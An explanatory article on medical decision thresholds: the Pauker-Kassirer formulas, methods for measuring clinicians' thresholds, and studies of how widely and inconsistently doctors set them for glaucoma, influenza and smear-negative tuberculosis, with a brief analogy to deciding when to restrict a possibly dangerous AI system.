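# Clinicians' Decision Thresholds: Their Spread, Their Inconsistency, and What They Suggest About Judgments of AI Danger

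## What is a decision threshold, and how can a clinician's be found?

In medicine, a decision threshold is the probability of a condition at which acting and not acting are equally good. A clinician should act, for instance by starting a drug, only when the probability is above the threshold. The idea comes from decision analysis, the quantitative study of choice under uncertainty. It entered medicine in 1975, when the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a short formula for the threshold in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Researchers have since used thresholds both to advise clinicians on when to act and to find out when they actually do, and these two uses are easy to confuse.

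Clinicians need a threshold because diagnosis seldom ends in certainty. Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, took the case of a patient who may have a deep vein thrombosis, a clot that can break loose and block the blood supply to the lungs. Anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting, lower that risk but can cause fatal bleeding. The doctor has finished her examination and still does not know whether there is a clot. If she treats and there is none, she has made a false positive error. If she does not treat and there is one, she has made a false negative error. She cannot drive down both at once, since the more readily she treats, the fewer clots she misses and the more healthy people she exposes to bleeding. Habbema drew rough figures for the chance of death in the short term from the medical literature:

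| | Treat | Do not treat |
|---|---|---|
| Clot present | 2% | 10% |
| No clot | 1% | 0% |

### The treatment threshold

Pauker and Kassirer worked within expected utility theory. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of a choice is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and the theory recommends the choice with the highest expected utility. Write p for the probability that the patient is ill. Then:

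EU(treat) = p · U(treated, ill) + (1 − p) · U(treated, healthy)

EU(do not treat) = p · U(untreated, ill) + (1 − p) · U(untreated, healthy)

Two differences carry all the information that matters. B, the net benefit, is how much better off an ill patient is with treatment than without it. H, the net harm, is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. Subtracting the second line from the first gives p · B − (1 − p) · H. Treatment is worthwhile when this quantity is positive, and the doctor is indifferent when p · B = (1 − p) · H, that is, when

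p = H / (H + B).

This is the treatment threshold, the decision threshold for treating when no further test is available. Some authors also write it as 1/(1 + B/H). In Habbema's example, B is 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points of mortality and H is 1, so the threshold is 1/9, or 11.1%. With B = 9 and H = 1, it is 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%.

B is a net figure. The 2% mortality among treated clot patients already includes deaths from bleeding, so subtracting the side effects of treatment again would set the threshold too high. B and H must also be in the same unit, whether deaths, years of healthy life or money. Habbema counted only deaths and stressed that the threshold depends heavily on the ratio of B to H. If a doctor knows only that the ratio is between 15 to 1 and 5 to 1, the threshold could be anywhere between 1 in 16 and 1 in 6. Within that range, the doctor has to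 decide on grounds other than short-term mortality.

The formula fits what doctors do in extreme cases. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, give two examples. A clinician may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but she wants to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. Between the extremes, the model is a simplification. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, list the 1975 paper's assumptions: the patient either has one particular illness or does not, a well-defined and effective treatment exists, and its benefit and cost are fixed quantities. A patient with a mild case, or with a similar-looking disease, does not fit neatly into the table.

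Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, generalize the formula to any choice between action and inaction, with B as the harm of under-acting and H as the harm of over-acting. It therefore applies to restricting an AI system that may be dangerous, where H is the net loss from restricting a safe system and B is the net harm avoided by restricting a dangerous one. Any threshold implies a judgment about how bad the two errors are relative to each other, and Nixon and colleagues use the formula to calculate that ratio from the threshold. Acting at a probability of 20% makes sense only if under-acting is at least four times as bad as over-acting, and at 6% the ratio must be about 16 to 1.

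### Adding a test

Usually the doctor has a third option, which is to order a test before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) accounts for this option by replacing the single threshold with two. Below the test threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, she should treat without testing. Between the two, she should order the test and follow its result.

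The two thresholds depend on how accurate the test is. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of ill patients who get a positive result, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of healthy patients who get a negative one. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) pointed out that when a test returns a number, as many blood tests do, a physician can choose a cutoff that raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, or the reverse.

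Compare testing with doing nothing. Testing gains B for patients who are ill and test positive, and it loses H for patients who are healthy and test positive anyway. The two options are equal when p · Se · B = (1 − p)(1 − Sp) · H, and this gives

test threshold = (1 − Sp)H / [(1 − Sp)H + Se · B].

Now compare testing with treating everyone. Treating everyone gains B for the ill patients whom the test would have missed, and loses H for the healthy patients whom a negative result would have spared. Setting these equal gives

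test-treatment threshold = Sp · H / [Sp · H + (1 − Se)B].

Take B = 9 and H = 1 again, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The test threshold is about 0.6% and the test-treatment threshold about 51%. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains such numbers more intuitively. A positive result raises a patient's probability of disease from 0.6% to 10%, the treatment threshold, and a negative result lowers it from 51% to 10%. Outside that range, the result cannot change the decision, so there is no reason to test.

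These formulas treat the test as harmless and free, and de Rooij and colleagues warn that a costly or invasive test may not be worth doing for a patient only just above the test threshold. The formulas can account for the test's burden on each patient, T, measured in the same units as B and H, by adding T to the numerator of the test threshold and subtracting it from the numerator of the test-treatment threshold. With T = 0.1, the range in the example shrinks to between 1.8% and 46%. For Habbema's clot patient, the definitive test was then venography, an X-ray of the veins after an injection of dye, which he assumed was never wrong. If it were also harmless, it would be worth doing for everybody about whom there was any doubt. But he put the risk of death from venography at 0.2%, and that alone moves the thresholds to 2.5% and 80%.

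### Four ways to find a person's threshold

The formula gives the threshold a clinician should have, given B and H. Researchers have used four methods to measure the threshold she actually has.

The quickest way to find a clinician's threshold is to ask for it. A **stated threshold** is the number a person gives when a researcher asks for the probability at which she would act. The method assumes that she has such a number, can express it as a percentage, and has understood which decision the question concerns. The last assumption matters because, in the example above, the same doctor should say 10% if no test is available and 51% if a good one is. Clinicians may also struggle with probabilities. Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, cite a body of research in which physicians estimated patients'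 risks inaccurately and disliked putting numbers on them.

A **rated threshold** is calculated without asking the clinician for a probability. The researcher asks how bad each of the two errors would be, say from 0 to 100, and divides the rating of the false positive by the sum of both ratings. Ratings of 10 for the false positive and 90 for the false negative give a threshold of 10%. Two ratings are enough because, as Jacobs and colleagues argue, every benefit of acting correctly is also a harm of failing to act, so the ratings of the errors already include the benefits. But the calculation is valid only if a rating of 90 means nine times as bad as a rating of 10, and people may mean only that it is much worse. A doctor who thinks both errors are serious and rates them 70 and 90 gets a threshold of 44%, regardless of the probability at which she would act in practice.

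To find a **calculated threshold**, the researcher lists each harm and benefit (death from the disease, death from the drug, lasting disability and so on), assigns each a probability and a weight, and computes H and B from the list. The figures may come from the clinician or from the literature. If a clinician's stated threshold differs from one calculated with published figures, the reason may be that she doesn't know those figures, but that can't explain a difference from a threshold calculated with her own.

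A calculated threshold is reliable only if the list of consequences is complete and the problem is set up correctly, and neither is easy to ensure. De Rooij and colleagues note that tuberculosis calculations that count only illness and death leave out the burden overtreatment places on a poor health system, and the danger that treatment for the wrong disease delays treatment for the right one. Setting up the problem wrongly can distort the threshold even more. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, used a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in patients who had already had one clot to calculate when such patients should stay on the drug. Treating the next clot as both the disease to diagnose and the outcome to prevent, which counts it twice, produced a threshold of 83%. When they instead took the patient's disposition to clot as given, and asked how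 high the risk of another clot had to be to justify treatment, the same data produced a threshold of 5.9%.

Jacobs and colleagues used a method between rating and calculating. Groups of postgraduate students, most of them doctors, listed the harms of each error, discussed them, and divided 100 points among them. The threshold was the total number of points they gave to the harms of a false positive. The students didn't write down the probability of each harm separately, so they had to account for it in their heads. The facilitators saw some of them argue hard for avoiding death without considering how rarely the error would lead to it.

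An **inferred threshold** is the probability at which a person switches from holding back to acting, estimated from their choices rather than from what they say their threshold is. Researchers observe these choices in practice or in vignettes (short written cases on which a participant decides). Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, gave 200 clinicians online vignettes about five common conditions, including influenza and pneumonia. They varied the probability of disease at random and asked each time whether the clinician would rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. The answers form a curve that shows both the test threshold and the test-treatment threshold. The data for two of the five conditions made little sense, and the researchers suspected that the way they had worded the vignettes was the cause.

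Boland and Lehmann instead gave glaucoma specialists 50 simulated patients with raised eye pressure and asked how likely they would be to recommend treatment, from "Definitely No" to "Definitely Yes". The doctors saw each patient's risk factors but not the overall risk of glaucoma within five years, which the researchers computed from a published equation. The researchers then fitted a regression to each doctor's answers to find the risk at which a yes and a no were equally likely.

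With this method, clinicians do what they do every day, but the researcher has to assume that they believe the risk the equation gives. If a doctor thinks every patient is at twice that risk, and treats at what she believes is 10%, the researcher will record a threshold of 5%. The researcher also has to assume that the doctor acts on overall risk. Two of Boland and Lehmann's 58 participants instead treated everyone above a fixed eye pressure, and the researchers had to leave them out. Three more recommended treatment for none of the 50 patients. The researchers set their thresholds halfway between the highest risk in the set and 100%, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. A doctor's choice may also reflect a guideline she follows rather than her own weighing of harms, an objection that both Jacobs and colleagues and de Rooij and colleagues raise against vignettes.

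### When disagreement is inconsistency

Suppose a doctor states a treatment threshold of 50% but also says that missing a case is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient. These statements conflict, because a 50% threshold implies that the two errors are equally bad, while her weights imply a threshold of 10%. If a patient has a 30% probability of disease, she follows her stated threshold and doesn't treat. By her own weights, treating would have an expected benefit of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 and an expected harm of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The gap between her two thresholds counts as an inconsistency because it leads her to give up something she herself values, which we can point out without sharing her values.

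The mismatch counts as inconsistency only if both numbers are answers to the same question. If she thought the researcher was asking when she would treat without testing first, 50% would be almost exactly right. The choice of method can also produce a mismatch. In the pilot by Jacobs and colleagues, two of the student groups divided points and also worked through vignettes about drug-resistant tuberculosis. Dividing points gave thresholds of about 51%, and the vignettes gave 36%. But the students had discussed the harms with one another before dividing the points, and the researchers suspect that "first do no harm" carries more weight in a discussion than in front of a case. They also ask whether there is a single true threshold for the two methods to find. The figures are group averages, so they do not show that any one student was inconsistent.

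Clinicians differ widely in their thresholds, but two of them can disagree without either being wrong, because B and H depend on what a person values and where she works. Djulbegovic and colleagues measure how far values alone can move a threshold. Some patients regard a clot as no worse than a major bleed, while others would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot. In the rivaroxaban calculation, with every medical fact held constant, going from the first attitude to the second lowers the threshold for staying on the drug from 5.9% to 0.3%. But if two doctors differ because one believes that the drug causes bleeding in 1% of patients and the other believes 5%, at least one of them is mistaken. A researcher who has only the thresholds cannot tell a difference in values from an error of fact.

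## How far apart are clinicians' thresholds for the same decision?

Researchers need to measure each clinician's threshold separately to find out how far clinicians differ. Many studies instead pool the answers and report one threshold for the whole group. Pooled thresholds can show that cardiologists differ from family doctors, or American doctors from Swiss ones, but two doctors in the same group may differ by much more than the groups do.

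### Bracketing a doctor's threshold

In *Derived thresholds*, Eisenberg and Hershey (1983) gave general practitioners a written case and asked them how probable the disease was and whether they would test, treat or do neither. The risk changed as the case changed. This description of the study comes from *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* (De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues, 2020).

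Suppose a doctor puts the probability of disease at 20% and would do nothing. A new finding raises her estimate to 45%, and she orders a test. Her test threshold must lie between 20% and 45%. If another finding raises her estimate to 70% and she treats at once, her test-treatment threshold lies between 45% and 70%.

Both ends of the bracket are the doctor's own estimates, so it will contain the probability at which she acts even if she overestimates how sick every patient is. Boland and Lehmann object that relying on doctors' own estimates makes one doctor's threshold hard to compare with another's. But they report that Eisenberg and Hershey's doctors varied in much the same way as their own later sample did.

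A bracket is also an imprecise measure. If three doctors have brackets of 10–30%, 20–45% and 25–60%, all three could have a threshold of 27%, or the lowest and highest thresholds could be 50 points apart. Early on, researchers summarized a group by finding the range of probability that fitted the most doctors, here 25–30%. That range shows where doctors might agree but shows little about how much they disagree. The method also gave researchers no statistical test for comparing two groups.

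Young, Eisenberg and colleagues (1986), in *Comparing Aggregate Estimates of Derived Thresholds for Clinical Decisions*, proposed averaging the midpoints of the brackets. In the example, the midpoints are 20%, 32.5% and 42.5%, and their mean is about 32%. Researchers can then use the mean and its standard error to compare groups with an ordinary t-test. Young and colleagues also offered a version that weights some brackets more than others, which makes sense because a narrow bracket locates a threshold far more precisely than a wide one.

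Midpoints are safer for comparing averages than for measuring spread. A doctor's midpoint depends partly on the two probabilities she happened to hold before and after the new information, so doctors' midpoints can be more or less spread out than their thresholds.

The best-known use of brackets concerned coronary arteriography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries taken after a doctor threads a tube into them and injects dye. Young, Fried and colleagues (1987), in *Do cardiologists have higher thresholds for recommending coronary arteriography than family physicians?*, analysed the answers of 235 cardiologists and family physicians about hypothetical patients with chest pain. The doctors estimated the probability of coronary disease and said whether they would recommend arteriography, first without an exercise test result and then with it. The cardiologists had a significantly higher threshold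 and recommended the procedure for fewer patients.

The cardiologists may have made fewer recommendations because they thought disease less likely in these patients, or because they needed a higher probability of disease before recommending the procedure. Counting recommendations could not have separated these explanations. Using the estimates, Young and colleagues found that the two groups did differ in how probable disease had to be before they would recommend the procedure. This finding compares only the groups' averages, which could be the same whether all cardiologists agreed with one another or half of them had lower thresholds than the typical family physician.

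### Reading a threshold off a curve

A second family of methods dispenses with the doctor's own estimate. The researcher takes the probability of disease from an equation or a clinical score, records a yes or a no for each patient, and fits a curve that shows how the share of yeses rises with the probability. The usual choice is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = a + b · x

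Here x is the probability of disease, P is the share of doctors who act at that probability, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. When half of the doctors act, P is 0.5, the left side is ln(1) = 0, and so

x = −a / b.

That value is the group's inferred threshold. With a = −2 and b = 8, for instance, it is 25%. The curve also gives the probabilities at which other shares of doctors would act, in this case about 11% for a quarter of them and about 39% for three quarters.

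Plasencia, Alderman and colleagues (1992), in *A Method to Describe Physician Decision Thresholds*, applied the method to real patients. They followed 127 consecutive people who completed a treadmill exercise test at two hospitals, and recorded whether the physician then diagnosed possible or definite coronary artery disease. A quarter of physicians made the diagnosis when the probability of disease after the test was 24% (95% confidence limits 7% to 35%), half when it was 54% (43% to 70%), and three quarters when it was 82% (67% to 100%). The sample was small for this purpose, and the confidence limits are wide.

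Two quite different groups of doctors would produce this curve. In one, each doctor has a fixed threshold, and the thresholds vary widely between doctors. In the other, every doctor has a threshold of 54% but applies it erratically, sometimes diagnosing disease at 24% and sometimes failing to at 82%. The data therefore don't show that half of all physicians have thresholds between 24% and 82%. Telling the two groups apart requires several decisions from each doctor and an analysis that keeps track of who made them.

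Plasencia and colleagues also found that, at the same probability of disease, the physicians were more likely to diagnose it if the treadmill test was positive or the patient smoked. Both facts presumably affect that probability, so the physicians seem to have given them more weight than the calculation did. This also flattens the curve, and would do so even if all the physicians had the same threshold. The gap between 24% and 82% is therefore best treated as a rough upper limit on the spread of thresholds. Diagnoses did not differ between the veterans' and the university hospital, between senior doctors and trainees, or between cardiologists and other internists, so these groupings don't explain the gap.

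Another difficulty is that the chosen outcome, calling a disease "possible", doesn't commit the doctor to any particular action. Coronary disease is plainly possible at a probability of 40%, and a doctor's threshold for using the word need not depend on the harms and benefits of any treatment.

### Fifty-six glaucoma specialists

Boland and Lehmann avoided the ambiguity of the group curve by fitting a separate curve to each doctor. This requires many decisions per person, so each of their glaucoma specialists assessed all 50 simulated patients with raised eye pressure.

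Boland and Lehmann built hypothetical patients from the published statistics of a large trial, the Ocular Hypertension Treatment Study. Each patient was a list of values: age, sex, eye pressure, corneal thickness, diabetes status, and two measures of early damage to the optic nerve or visual field. The patients' average calculated risk of glaucoma within five years was 13.8%, close to the 14.3% in a separate group of real patients. Boland and Lehmann recruited doctors by e-mail from the American Glaucoma Society, which had about 500 members, and paid them $150 each for a task of 30 to 45 minutes. They stopped enrolling at 58 doctors, having passed their target of 50.

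The specialists answered on a seven-point scale, which the researchers then reduced to three levels. "Definitely" and "Probably No" became No, the matching answers on the other side became Yes, and the three in the middle became Unsure. With three levels there are two curves for each doctor, one for the chance that she answers at least Unsure and one for the chance that she answers Yes. The curves share a slope b and have different intercepts, a_U and a_Y. Boland and Lehmann defined the threshold as the risk r at which Yes and No are equally likely. The log-odds of a Yes are a_Y + b · r. A No is any answer below Unsure, so its log-odds are −(a_U + b · r). Setting the two equal gives

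r = −(a_U + a_Y) / 2b.

This is the point halfway between the risk at which her chance of answering No falls to 50% and the risk at which her chance of answering Yes reaches 50%. If those risks are 10% and 24%, her threshold is 17%. For the two doctors who were never unsure, the two intercepts are the same and the formula reduces to −a/b, as for the simple logistic curve.

Boland and Lehmann excluded the two doctors who treat by eye pressure alone, which left 56 thresholds with a mean of 23%. The most common values were between 10% and 20%, and the distribution had a long right tail. An expert panel had suggested treating at a five-year risk of 15%, and a decision analysis had produced a threshold of 10%. Some specialists recommended treatment for all or nearly all of the 50 patients, and others for almost none.

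The researchers summarized the distribution with a beta curve, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 2.56 and 9.14. Its mean is about 22% and its standard deviation about 12 percentage points. According to the curve, the middle 80% of specialists have thresholds between roughly 8% and 38%. By the formula for the treatment threshold, a doctor with an 8% threshold acts as if leaving a future glaucoma patient untreated were about 11 times as bad as treating someone who would never have developed the disease, while a doctor with a 38% threshold acts as if it were less than twice as bad.

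The upper end of the distribution is the least certain. Three of the 56 specialists never recommended treatment, and Boland and Lehmann set their thresholds halfway between the riskiest case and 100%, which must be above 50%. Without those three, the mean would fall to around 20%. Other high thresholds are based on few cases, since most of the simulated patients were at low risk. Every threshold is also an estimate from 50 answers, so the estimates would vary somewhat even if all the specialists had the same threshold.

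The doctors were also unusually similar. All but one had specialist training in glaucoma, and on average they devoted 77% of their practice to it. Boland and Lehmann warn that the group does not represent ophthalmologists in general. General ophthalmologists, who see glaucoma less often, might differ more from one another, but the study can't confirm this.

### Different thresholds or different readings of risk?

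Since the specialists never saw the calculated risk, some of the recorded spread may come from how they read the risk factors. If all 56 had the same threshold of 20%, a doctor at the low end of the recorded spread would have to estimate risks at two and a half times their calculated values, and a doctor at the high end would have to estimate them at about half.

Errors of that size are common, at least among general practitioners. De Alencastro and colleagues gave Swiss and American general practitioners vignettes about sore throat and suspected appendicitis, and asked them for a probability of disease and a decision. They took the true probability from published clinical scores, which add up points for signs such as fever or tenderness. Only 39% of the estimates for sore throat and 29% of those for appendicitis fell in the right range. Of the 95 estimates for sore throat cases with a true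 probability of streptococcal infection of 11–17%, 20 were around 10% or lower and 36 were above 40%.

Glaucoma specialists may well judge glaucoma better than general practitioners judge sore throats. Boland and Lehmann report that the specialists' recommendations followed the calculated risk fairly closely. When a specialist gave two patients different recommendations, the one she was keener to treat had the higher calculated risk about 81% of the time. But this figure measures only how well a doctor ranks her patients by risk. A specialist who estimated every risk at twice its calculated value would rank her patients perfectly, yet her recorded threshold would be half her real one. More than half of the participants had never used a risk calculator in practice, so they had had little chance to notice whether their estimates were too high or too low.

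The study therefore gives good evidence that specialists disagree about whom to treat, and weaker evidence that they disagree about how much risk justifies treatment. The distinction hardly matters to the patient. Half of the area under the fitted curve lies below a risk of about 20%, so roughly half of specialists would advise a patient at that risk to start treatment, whatever the reason for their disagreement. But the distinction affects how the disagreement could be reduced. Showing every specialist the calculated risk would bring their decisions closer together if they were misjudging that risk, but would do much less if they weighed the two errors differently. Boland and Lehmann proposed using their method for this kind of before-and-after comparison.

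De Alencastro and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether doctors consult a probability at all. In the appendicitis cases, the practitioners' decisions agreed better with the patient's risk category on the score (low, medium or high) than with the probability they had just written down. Agreement was 0.74 with the category and 0.61 with the probability, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The practitioners may have recognized a pattern of symptoms that calls for a scan, and given a probability only because the questionnaire required one. But in the sore throat cases, decisions agreed slightly better with the probability (0.70) than with the category (0.66), so pattern recognition can't be the full explanation. Where doctors do decide this way, an inferred threshold still describes what they do, but they may never have had a threshold probability in mind.

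### Asking thirty-four doctors for their numbers

When doctors state their thresholds directly, their answers don't depend on how accurately they judge a particular patient's risk. Ludemann and Miller surveyed the 24 residents and 10 faculty members of a family medicine programme in Colorado, and published every answer. For each of five diseases, they asked for the probability below which the doctor would rule the disease out and the probability above which she would treat it. These correspond roughly to the test threshold and the test-treatment threshold.

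Much of the initial spread in the doctors' thresholds came from confused answers. For pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in the lungs, the mean probability below which doctors would rule out the disease was at first 21%, with a standard deviation of 33 points. Four doctors had given figures such as 97%, apparently meaning how sure they wanted to be that the patient did *not* have the disease. Five more gave pairs of answers that contradicted each other, such as ruling out a sore throat below 90% and treating it above 60%. After Ludemann and Miller corrected or removed these nine doctors' answers, the mean for pulmonary embolism fell to 4.8% and the standard deviation to 4.9 points.

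The correction did far less to the thresholds for treatment:

| | Rule out: all 34 | Rule out: after correction | Treat: all 34 | Treat: after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streptococcal sore throat | 34% (30) | 20% (14) | 70% (22) | 73% (15) |
| Pulmonary embolism | 21% (33) | 5% (5) | 71% (26) | 77% (19) |
| Appendicitis | 22% (34) | 7% (13) | 73% (23) | 78% (17) |
| Meningitis | 19% (32) | 4% (5) | 66% (27) | 70% (24) |
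| Influenza | 38% (26) | 30% (21) | 72% (24) | 77% (16) |

(Means, with standard deviations in brackets, in percentage points.)

So these doctors came close to agreeing on when to stop worrying about a clot in the lungs or meningitis, and disagreed a great deal about when to start treating either. Among the ten faculty members, who taught the residents, one would treat a pulmonary embolism at 20% and three at 95%. (Another answered 0%, having said that he or she would rule the disease out below 50%.)

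The remaining spread is hard to interpret. Ludemann and Miller call their own survey clumsy, and point out that the doctors favoured round numbers and may have let one answer influence the next. The doctors may also have had different tests in mind when they gave their thresholds for treatment. Still, the survey is a reason to be cautious about stated thresholds. More than a quarter of these trained doctors seem to have misunderstood the question, and nobody would have noticed from an anonymous table of averages. Surveys of tuberculosis doctors, which de Rooij and colleagues review, rely on the same kind of question.

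### American and Swiss doctors

Two studies compared American and Swiss doctors. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn fitted curves to the vignette decisions of 200 clinicians in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*. De Alencastro and colleagues later used the same method on 287 questionnaires, 201 Swiss and 86 American. In both studies, the test threshold is the probability of disease at which half of the doctors rule the disease out and half test or treat. The test-treatment threshold is the probability at which half treat without testing.

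| | Test threshold, US | Test threshold, Switzerland | Test-treatment threshold, US | Test-treatment threshold, Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 4.5% | 32% | 55% | 68% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 3.8% | 0.7% | 76% | 58% |
| Pneumonia | – | – | 48% | 64% |
| Appendicitis | 48% | 54% | 74% | 68% |
| Streptococcal sore throat | 16% | 17% | 61% | 100% |

The top three rows are from Ebell, Locatelli and Senn, and the bottom two are from De Alencastro and colleagues. Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden blockage of the heart's blood supply, and includes heart attacks. The American test threshold for pneumonia tended to be higher.

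The typical Swiss doctor would rule out influenza without testing at probabilities below 32%, while the typical American would do so only below 4.5%. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large (p < 0.001). Swiss doctors may be more troubled by unnecessary treatment, but the formulas for the test and treatment thresholds suggest that this isn't the full explanation. If both groups had the same harmless test in mind and differed only in how they weighed unnecessary treatment against untreated influenza, the odds at both thresholds should differ by the same factor. The Swiss odds at the test threshold are ten times the American odds, so the Swiss treatment threshold should be about 92%, but it was 68%. Something to do with testing itself, such as its price, its availability or the habit of doing it, probably accounts for part of the gap. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn suspect that differences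 between the two countries' health systems also contribute.

Swiss doctors were less hesitant than Americans in acute coronary syndrome, treating without further tests at a 58% probability of disease, while the Americans waited until 76% (p = 0.005). Both groups tested across a wider range of probabilities there than in influenza, which the researchers consider sensible because a wrong diagnosis would be much worse. The remaining differences in their study could be due to chance, with p-values between 0.076 and 0.11. The data for the deep vein thrombosis and urinary tract infection scenarios made little sense. The journal published a correction to the article in May 2015, and anyone relying on a particular figure should check it against that notice.

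Some other figures in the table should not be read too literally. The Swiss test-treatment threshold of 100% for sore throat means that Swiss doctors preferred a test however strong the symptoms were. De Alencastro and colleagues attribute this to Swiss training, which follows guidelines that recommend a rapid test even when infection is likely. The vignettes with the strongest symptoms were labelled only as having a probability of infection above 53%, so there was little data for fitting the curve near the top of the scale, and the confidence interval runs from 70% to 100%. Practitioners over 50 also had a higher threshold than younger ones (99% against 78%).

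The test thresholds for appendicitis, at around 50%, are almost certainly too high. The researchers took the vignettes' probabilities from studies in hospitals, where appendicitis is more common, so even the mildest vignettes carried a risk of up to 39%. This error affects both countries equally, so it doesn't distort the comparison between them. Differences in recruitment might distort it, because the Swiss doctors came mostly from two professional networks, while the Americans had clicked on a banner on a medical website.

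None of these figures shows how far apart individual doctors are, and their apparent precision can mislead. *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* (2022), another vignette study, gives a test threshold of 23.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 21.9% to 24.7%. The interval describes uncertainty about the group's threshold, and it would shrink as more clinicians took part, however much they disagreed with one another. The 23.7% threshold is also about five times the American threshold for influenza in the 2015 study. Differences in the clinicians and cases were enough to move a group's threshold for the same disease by 19 percentage points.

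## Do clinicians' thresholds fit the harms and benefits they themselves state?

To check whether a doctor's threshold fits her own view of the harms and benefits, researchers need both the threshold she states or rates and one calculated from her estimates of each harm and benefit. Few studies have collected both, and the main ones all concern whether to treat suspected tuberculosis when the usual laboratory test is negative.

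### The patient with a negative smear

Tuberculosis of the lungs is a bacterial infection that kills many untreated patients. In poorer countries the standard test has long been the sputum smear, in which a technician looks through a microscope for bacteria in mucus the patient has coughed up. The smear misses many cases. A laboratory can also try to grow the bacteria in a culture, but this is slow, many hospitals can't do it, and it misses cases too. Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues (2014), in *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, put its sensitivity at 60% at most.

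A doctor whose patient has a long-standing cough, a fever and a negative smear therefore has to decide without proof. Waiting may leave a deadly disease untreated, but treatment may expose someone without the disease to months of antibiotics that can damage the liver. Several national guidelines recommended waiting for proof, while clinicians at referral hospitals argued for treating most patients who had the typical symptoms. Faster genetic tests have since come into use, but according to *Factors associated with tuberculosis treatment initiation among bacteriologically negative individuals*, doctors worldwide still make more than a third of their diagnoses of lung tuberculosis after a negative bacteriological test.

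Pauker and Kassirer's formula fits this decision well because the treatment works and there is often no further test to order. The decision is also useful for detecting inconsistency, because most people would agree that missing a case is much worse than giving an unnecessary course of antibiotics. A threshold near 50% would therefore be hard to reconcile with almost anyone's view of the harms.

### Twenty-eight health workers in Rwanda

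Yet the 18 clinicians and 10 public health specialists whom Basinga and colleagues questioned in Rwanda gave thresholds near 50%. These two groups often disagree about this decision, because public health officials worry about treating too many people and clinicians worry about denying treatment to someone who is ill. The 2007 study is the earliest of the five on tuberculosis thresholds that de Rooij and colleagues found in their literature search.

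Basinga and colleagues asked each participant for a stated threshold. They also asked for the ingredients of a calculated one: how much death and illness the disease and the treatment cause, how heavily each of these should count, and what the treatment costs. They then calculated a threshold from the participants' own answers and another from published data. The medians were far apart:

| | Median threshold | Implied badness of a missed case, relative to a needless treatment |
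|---|---|---|
| Stated | 52.5% | 0.9 times |
| Calculated from the participants' own estimates | 11.9% | 7 times |
| Calculated from the literature | 2.7% | 36 times |

Taken at face value, the stated threshold implies that giving tuberculosis drugs to a healthy person is slightly worse than leaving a tuberculosis patient untreated, but the participants' own estimates of harms and benefits do not imply this.

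The gap between the two calculated figures is less telling, because Basinga and colleagues left cost and regret out of the calculation from the literature. (Regret here is the extra weight a person gives to a death because a wrong decision caused it.) De Rooij and colleagues report that without cost and regret, the participants' own estimates gave 2.8%, almost the same as the figure from the literature. So on balance the participants were not badly misinformed about the disease or the drugs. Cost and regret raised their calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, and nothing they reported explains the rest of the gap to 52.5%. For a threshold of 52.5% to be right, a needless treatment would have to be about eight times as bad, relative to a missed case, as their answers implied.

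The participants may have misunderstood the question and given their test-treatment threshold instead of their treatment threshold. If they had in mind a sputum culture with a sensitivity of 60% and no false positives, a treatment threshold of 11.9% would give a test-treatment threshold of about 25%. To reach 52.5%, they would need to have been thinking of a test that catches nearly nine cases in ten. This confusion could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

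The two professions did disagree about money. The median clinician put the cost of treatment at $300 and the cost of a life at $5,000, while the median public health officer put them at $20 and $500. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance (P = 0.0002 for treatment, 0.009 for a life). The difference over treatment looks like a disagreement about fact, unless the two groups were counting different expenses, and the difference over a life is at least partly a disagreement about values. But the two differences nearly cancel in a threshold, which depends only on the relative size of the two harms. Treatment costs 6% of a life by the clinicians' figures and 4% by the officers'. Both percentages are large compared with the risk of dying from the drugs, so cost is probably a major reason the calculated threshold rose to 11.9%.

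The choice among these three numbers matters for patients. Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues (2017), in *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, used the Rwandan treatment threshold of 12% for Uganda, where nobody had calculated one. They estimated that 17% of Ugandan patients with HIV, suspected tuberculosis and a negative smear had the disease. If no other test is available, a doctor with a threshold of 12% should treat such a patient, but a doctor with a threshold of 52.5% should not. The two doctors can disagree even with Xpert, a genetic test that finds 61% of cases in this group. A negative Xpert result lowers a 40% probability of tuberculosis to about 21%, and the first doctor would still treat the patient while the second would not.

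At a threshold of 2.7%, doctors would treat almost everybody. In *Effect of applying a treatment threshold in a population*, Van den Ende, Mugabekazi and colleagues (2010) studied 300 Rwandan patients with a chronic cough and calculated a threshold of 2.6%, again without cost or regret, at which all 300 would be treated. It is reasonable to doubt that a calculation with this result counts every harm. That doubt applies to the literature threshold as a guide to practice, but it applies less to the comparison between 52.5% and 11.9%, because the 11.9% includes the cost and regret that the participants reported.

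The study's size is a more serious limitation. The figures are medians from 28 people, and they don't show how many individuals contradicted themselves or by how much.

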